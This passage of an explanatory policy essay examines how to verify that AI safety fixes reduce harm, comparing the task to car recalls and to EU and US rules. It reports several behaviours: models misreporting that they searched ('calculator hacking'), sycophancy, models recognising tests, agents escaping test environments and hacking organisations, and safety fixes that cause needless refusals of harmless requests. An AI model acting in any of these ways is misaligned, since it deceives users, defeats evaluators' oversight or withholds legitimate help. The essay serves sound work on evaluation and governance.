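The predictions were less impressive when behaviour hardly changed. For GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would stay the same was about as accurate overall as the predictions. The worst error was for a fault called calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had carried out a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 35.2. They blame most of their largest errors on differences between the simulated setting and the real product, which engineers may be able to reduce.

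A recorded conversation stops being a valid test once the new model replies differently, because the real user's next message was a response to the old model's reply. The method therefore normally tests only one reply per conversation. This could seriously limit its use for faults such as sycophancy, which may build up over many turns, although in early experiments longer simulations did not improve the predictions much.

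Outsiders without access to OpenAI's private conversations can use public ones. With WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the researchers correctly predicted 63.9% of the time which of two models would behave better. Their predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent private data. An outside group could detect a large improvement this way, but probably not a modest one.

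### New faults and needless refusals

Calculator hacking is also a fault that arrived with an update. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and no existing test covered it. Williams and colleagues later ran an automated search through simulated GPT-5.1 conversations and found that this search would have revealed the fault before release. A test that covered only the repaired fault could not have done so, however many cases it contained.

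Adding even a few lines of instructions to a prompt can make a model worse at some tasks. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) describes experiments in which such additions affected three abilities in different directions: keeping to a strict data format, citing sources properly and following instructions. A developer who measured only one ability could call the change an improvement and miss the harm to another.

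Safety fixes often make a model refuse too much. In PatchBench, the needless refusals were mainly of harmless requests that resembled the repaired failure. Such refusals are easy to underestimate because harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones.

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains a harmful request, and a fix makes the model refuse 90% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. On a test with 500 of each, it would stop 450 harmful requests and refuse only five harmless ones, which looks excellent. In a million real conversations, it would stop 90 harmful requests and refuse 9,999 harmless ones, or about 111 for every harmful request stopped. That could still be worthwhile if the harm is grave, such as help with a weapon, but probably not if it is mild rudeness.

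To catch side effects, the company needs a regression suite that includes harmless requests very similar to the harmful ones. The suite should contain a chemistry student's question about toxic gases as well as a request for a cake recipe. The company also needs to search ordinary conversations for faults that nobody thought to test for.

### How many times to repeat a prompt

After a fix, people often try the prompt that caused the trouble and post the good answer. If the old model failed on that prompt only 5% of the time, one good answer is almost no evidence that the fix worked. By the rule of three, it takes about 60 good answers in a row to show that the model now fails less than 5% of the time, and about 300 to show less than 1%.

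Showing that the fix reduced failures takes more replies if failures were already rare. The table gives the number needed from each version for an 80% chance of detecting that the rate has halved:

| Failure rate before the fix | Failure rate after | Replies needed from each version |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | About 120 |
| 2% | 1% | About 2,300 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | About 23,500 |

This is much easier than for cars, because a company can generate 23,500 replies in an afternoon.

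A tester needs to try many different prompts to find the ones that cause failures, and then repeat those to measure how often each one fails. Suppose the new model always fails on 10% of prompts and never on the rest. A tester who asks ten randomly chosen prompts 100 times each has a 35% chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 replies. Asking 1,000 different prompts once each would reveal about 100 failures.

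The number of attempts also matters in real use. If a harmful request succeeds 5% of the time, someone who tries it 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. For faults that people exploit on purpose, the company should also report how often a user succeeds at least once in, say, 20 attempts.

Some failures are so rare that even a very large test will probably miss them. If a disastrous reply occurs once in 10 million conversations, a test of one million has about a 90% chance of missing it. Testers can choose conversations in which the failure is more likely and then correct their estimate of its rate for that choice, but they have to know which kinds of conversations make it more likely.

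### Changes after the test

A company can change a chatbot every week by training the model further, rewriting its system prompt or connecting it to new tools, and each change can weaken a fix that passed its tests. The chatbot's users change too. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more within a single release than from one release to the next. Some of that variation occurred while OpenAI was updating the system prompt and other settings, so nobody can say how much came from those updates and how much from changes in users. Either way, a test on release day isn't a reliable guide to how the product will behave two months later.

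Whether a fix survives further training depends on both the fix and the training. Kutasov and colleagues trained a smaller Claude model on documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude, then trained it further while repeating their tests. The improvement lasted, and the model's behaviour kept improving. However, the further training was itself meant to make the model less harmful, so the experiment is weaker evidence about what would happen if a company next trained the model only to write better code.

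Further training can also change how well a model recognises tests. In the Olmo 3 models, whose makers publish versions from each stage of training, replies that mentioned a test were very rare at first and became several times as common after the models trained on example conversations. A company that runs the same test after each stage could therefore see the score improve because the model had become better at recognising the test.

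The company can address these problems by repeating the tests after every change, including changes to the system prompt. Ideally it would run the old and new versions on the same day with the same grader, since a change in the grader can look like a change in the model. It should also give the model the tools it now has in the real product. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* presents a test designed for such comparisons over time. The test measures evaluation awareness but doesn't remove it, and the paper calls this awareness "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument".

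Releasing the change to a few users first gives some protection against faults that the tests miss. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends starting with 5–10% of traffic, watching errors and user feedback for 24 to 48 hours, and going back to the old version if results get worse. For a service with a million conversations a day, 5% over two days is 100,000 conversations. That is enough to detect a fault that affects one conversation in 1,000, but a fault that affects one in 100,000 would have about a 37% chance of not appearing. Even if the fault did appear, user feedback might not reveal it, because users may like the faulty behavior, as they did with the sycophantic version of ChatGPT.

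## What would a recall-style check of an AI model require?

A recall-style check would compare how often a model causes harm before and after a fix, and let someone outside the company examine the evidence. The European Commission can now demand much of what such a check needs. But neither the EU's rules nor the frontier-AI laws of California and New York require a developer to show that harm became rarer after a fix.

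### Who can demand proof

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and sets stricter duties for the most advanced ones. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three increasingly forceful powers of the Commission's AI Office, which can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and request changes. A developer that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

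Under Article 92 of the Act, the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and request access to it, including its source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure, under which the Commission can ask for the same access the developer's employees have and can make the developer turn off logging that would record what the testers do. Turning off this logging keeps a held-out test useful, because a developer can't train its model on questions the developer has never seen.

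Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The article contains no test of whether the measure worked. The 2026 regulation comes closer. After closing a case without a fine, the Commission can reopen it if the measures it requested are "ineffective". This is the nearest European equivalent of NHTSA's recall query, but the regulation doesn't define "ineffective" or require the developer to collect the data needed to judge it. (The wording is also awkward. For requested measures, it cites the paragraph of Article 93 about commitments that developers offer, not the one about requests.)

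Article 55 requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents and "possible corrective measures to address them". A voluntary code of practice sets out the details. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta had not as of May 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the code's section on serious incidents, which gives developers two to 15 days to send a first report, depending on the harm. They then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

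An incident counts as resolved once the developer has "adopted corrective measures" to repair the harm where possible and to assess and reduce the risk. The developer doesn't have to show that similar incidents became less frequent, so it could file its final report while the fault continued, much as a carmaker can report a 99% completion rate for a remedy that doesn't work.

The code is stricter about tests. A developer's evaluations have to assess how far its safety measures "work as planned", whether anyone has got around them, and how likely they are to weaken later. The code lists large samples, statistical power, control of confounders, and graders who don't know what they are grading among the ways to show that an evaluation is sound. If a deliberate change undermines the developer's earlier case that the model is safe, the developer has to complete a new assessment before releasing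 the change. US recall law has no such step for cars. But the code doesn't apply its standards for evaluations to counts of real incidents.

*Reporting Template* (2025), a form for serious AI incidents, has spaces for the remedial action, the likely root causes and the estimated number of users affected. To calculate a rate, an analyst would also need a measure of exposure.

The Commission may soon open its first cases. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that it is preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents broke out of test environments in the summer and hacked other organisations. Legal experts question whether the Act covers these breaches, because it exempts research and the breaches happened during testing. If the Commission does ask whether the companies' new containment works, it will have few incidents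 to judge by, and a few months without another escape would be weak evidence that it does.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The report must include the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. It doesn't have to describe the correction or show that it worked. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires a similar report within 72 hours. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish such frameworks. A published framework lets outsiders check whether a company followed its own procedures, but it isn't evidence that a particular fix worked.

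Congress is considering three main proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous AI models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verifiers and set no binding federal safety standards.

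These powers centre on the decision to release a model, so their value for checking fixes depends partly on whether the regulator treats an updated model as a new one. Never doing so would let a developer change a released model every week without another test, while always doing so would make an urgent fix wait for approval.

Anthropic has pitched a narrower bill, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. That may be a reasonable threshold for blocking models, but it would be far too high for checking corrections, because it would exclude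 both ChatGPT's flattery and Grok's sexualised images.

### From miles to conversations

Most of what NHTSA asked Tesla about Autopilot has an equivalent for AI models:

| For cars | For AI models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven with the system on | Conversations, or tasks that an AI agent attempts | One agent task may involve a single action or thousands |
| Date the car installed the remedy | Model version and system prompt behind each reply | Either can change without the user noticing |
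| Crashes | Harmful events that a person has confirmed | A harmful reply may leave no visible damage |
| Cars still without the remedy | Users still on the old version | A company can move everyone to the new version within a day or so |
| Updates outside the recall | Every other change released that week | Changes to filters, tools and system prompts all count |
| Predicted reduction in crashes | Predicted reduction in harmful events | A large company can check its prediction much sooner |

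Total conversations are a crude measure of exposure, as total mileage is for school-bus violations. Suppose an AI agent used only for programming wrongly deletes files in one of every 1,000 tasks. The company releases a fix that doesn't work in the same week as an email feature, which never causes deletions and soon accounts for half of all tasks. Deletions per task fall by half, but programmers are as likely to lose files as before. The company should measure deletions per programming task instead.

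The developer also has to record which model, system prompt, tools and filters produced each reply. Businesses that build products on a model often write their own system prompts, so a fix that works in the developer's chatbot may fail in their apps. These businesses can complain to the European Commission if they think a model's developer has broken its duties under the Act. Their complaints could reveal failed fixes, as car owners' complaints to NHTSA have done.

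Finding a comparison group can be easier than it is for cars, because the old model still exists as a file. The developer can run it on copies of recent conversations and compare its replies with the new model's without showing them to anyone, so nobody has to remain exposed to the fault. But like OpenAI's tests on recorded conversations, this comparison can't show what a user would have done next. A staged rollout is better for that, if the possible harm is mild enough to allow one.

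### An improvement that the flags don't show

Suppose a harmful reply occurs in five of every 100,000 conversations before a fix and in one of every 100,000 after it. The company can't read that many conversations, so it uses a classifier, a program that flags the ones likely to be harmful. The classifier catches 90% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

| Per 100,000 conversations | Before the fix | After the fix |
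|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations | 5 | 1 |
| Harmful conversations flagged | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 100 | 100 |
| Total flags | About 104 | About 101 |

Harm has fallen by 80%, but flags have fallen by only 3%. A count of about 100 typically varies by ten or so by chance, so the flag count doesn't reveal the improvement.

Collecting more flags is a poor solution. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the company would need about 12 million conversations from each version. The false-alarm rate would also have to stay almost constant. If the new model wrote in a slightly different style and the rate rose from 0.1% to 0.1036%, the extra false alarms would hide the whole improvement, however many conversations the company collected.

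Having people review the flags works much better. On average, they would confirm 4.5 harmful conversations per 100,000 before the fix and 0.9 after it. About 320,000 conversations from each version would then be enough, yielding around 14 confirmed cases before the fix and three after. Reviewers would have to read about 660 flagged conversations in total. At five minutes each, that is 55 hours of work, which a large AI company can easily staff.

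Reviewing flagged conversations can't reveal what the classifier missed, though. Suppose the fix only changed the wording of harmful replies, and the classifier now catches 18% of them instead of 90%. Five harmful conversations would still occur in every 100,000, but reviewers would confirm only 0.9 of them on average. The company would report the same 80% improvement it would have reported if the fix had worked.

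Reading unflagged conversations at random would be a slow way to discover this, since only about one in 24,000 would be harmful. Testers would find out faster by provoking harmful replies from the new model, mixing them with ordinary conversations, and counting how many the classifier catches. A hundred harmful replies would easily be enough to tell a catch rate of 90% from one of 18%.

### Where the comparison with cars breaks down

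People whose requests the fix blocks may try to get around it, which can distort the results of a staged rollout. Suppose two equal groups would each make 1,000 harmful requests, and the old version grants them all. The fix blocks half the requests in the updated group, but 200 of those blocked requests then succeed through borrowed accounts that still have the old version. The updated group now gets 500 harmful replies and the other group gets 1,200. Comparing the groups gives a 58% reduction, although the fix blocked 50% of the updated group's requests and total harmful replies fell by only 15%. The company should therefore count attempts as well as successes, and repeat the measurement once everyone has the fix.

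**Harm can happen where the developer doesn't see it.** If a fraudster asks a chatbot for a convincing letter from a bank, the developer's records contain the letter but not the theft. The police may record the theft without learning that a chatbot was involved, or which version. The code requires developers to look for incidents in police reports, news stories, social media and incident databases. These sources can reveal new kinds of harm, but they are unreliable for comparing rates of harm over time because the amount of publicity changes.

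*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents to include events that could have caused harm but didn't. Counting these gives an analyst more data, but as with counts of cars that illegally pass school buses, the extra data helps only if reducing near misses also reduces harm. To investigate harm that did occur, the developer must be able to trace it to a specific conversation and software version. According to the code, this information may already be lost or overwritten by the time a developer learns of an incident.

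A developer may have promised some business customers not to keep their conversations. Its incident rate then covers only the users whose conversations it keeps, who may use the model quite differently from those customers.

Models that anyone can download are the hardest to correct. The developer can publish a fixed version, but it can't make people install it and usually doesn't know how many still run the old one, so it can't report even a completion rate. The Commission can request a recall, but that won't retrieve copies already on people's computers. Users can also train a safeguard out of the corrected version. One advantage for testing is that outsiders can run the old and new versions side by side for as long as they like, without the developer's permission.

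A company may also replace a model before recording enough incidents to judge the fix. Suppose a fault harms someone in one of every 10 million conversations and a fix halves the rate. The company needs 480 million conversations to record 48 incidents before the fix, and another 480 million afterwards for comparison. Collecting both sets would take about ten days for a service with 100 million conversations a day, but more than two and a half years for a service with one million a day, which would probably have replaced the model several times by then.

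If a developer replaces a model before anyone has verified its fix, a regulator should keep counting the same kind of incident in the new model. The count would no longer isolate the effect of the original fix, but it would still show whether the danger had gone away.

### How an outside check could work

The EU's incident reports could support a real check of a fix with a few additions. After a serious incident:

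1. The developer releases the fix and reports the fault, its suspected cause, the products and versions affected, and the reduction in harm it expects.
2. It keeps the old version available to independent evaluators.
3. The evaluators run both versions on test cases that the developer hasn't seen.
4. They review a random sample of flagged conversations from each version, without knowing which version produced them, and check how many known harmful replies the classifier catches.
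5. After 30 days and again after 90, the developer publishes the number of confirmed harmful events, the number of relevant conversations, and a list of everything else it changed. If there are too few events to judge the fix, it says so.

Access to the old version is important, but the code doesn't guarantee it. It requires developers to give outside evaluators free access to their most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. Comparing those two versions can show what all the safeguards achieve together, but not what the latest fix added. The Commission could also encourage better follow-up by changing the code's definition of "resolved" so that an incident stays open until the developer has reported these results.

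Regulators may not have enough staff to do the evaluations. Christoph describes the AI Office's unit for the most advanced models as small, and cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar point about CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI. But it suggests that government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than private ones while there are only about five leading developers.

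Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups have asked the Senate to require independent audits. Under Anthropic's draft bill, developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. But an evaluator who wants next year's contract would still have a reason to be lenient. When the Commission appoints experts, it has to consider any contracts they have had with the developer over at least the previous 12 months. A regulator could go further by choosing the evaluator itself and charging the developer for the work.

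American developers may soon have auditors who could do some of this work. According to Hashim and colleagues, a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

### What developers might object to

Under the procedure above, developers could release an urgent fix immediately, so the extra checks wouldn't delay it. They could keep the old version for evaluators without leaving any users on it.

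Privacy is a stronger objection, because people tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and suicidal thoughts, and few expect an outside auditor to read what they wrote. Developers could remove identifying details, let evaluators work only on company premises, and release only totals. Even then, a detailed account of someone's life may identify them. For the most sensitive subjects, regulators may have to rely on volunteers and artificial test conversations, and accept weaker evidence about ordinary use.

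Developers can also argue that publishing the results would help people get around their safeguards. This is a good reason to keep the test prompts secret, but usually not the incident rates, because an attacker learns little from hearing that harmful replies fell from five per 100,000 conversations to one. For something as dangerous as help with biological weapons, the developer could report the rates only to the regulator.

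Another worry is that honest counts could become evidence in a lawsuit. Under the code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but a court might still consider the facts in the report. The SAFE AI Act would add to this worry by making developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. A company that fears liability may search less thoroughly for incidents. Regulators can make this less likely by testing the company's detection system with known cases and by punishing poor record-keeping more severely than high counts reported honestly.

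Some supporters of regulation think detailed rules would soon be out of date. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI-policy group, says he wants a competitive market of independent verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes". Competition could well produce better tests than a fixed list in a statute. But to hold verifiers accountable, somebody has to measure the outcomes, using the same definition of harm before and after each fix. Developers who can choose their own verifier also have a reason to pick the one that is easiest to satisfy.
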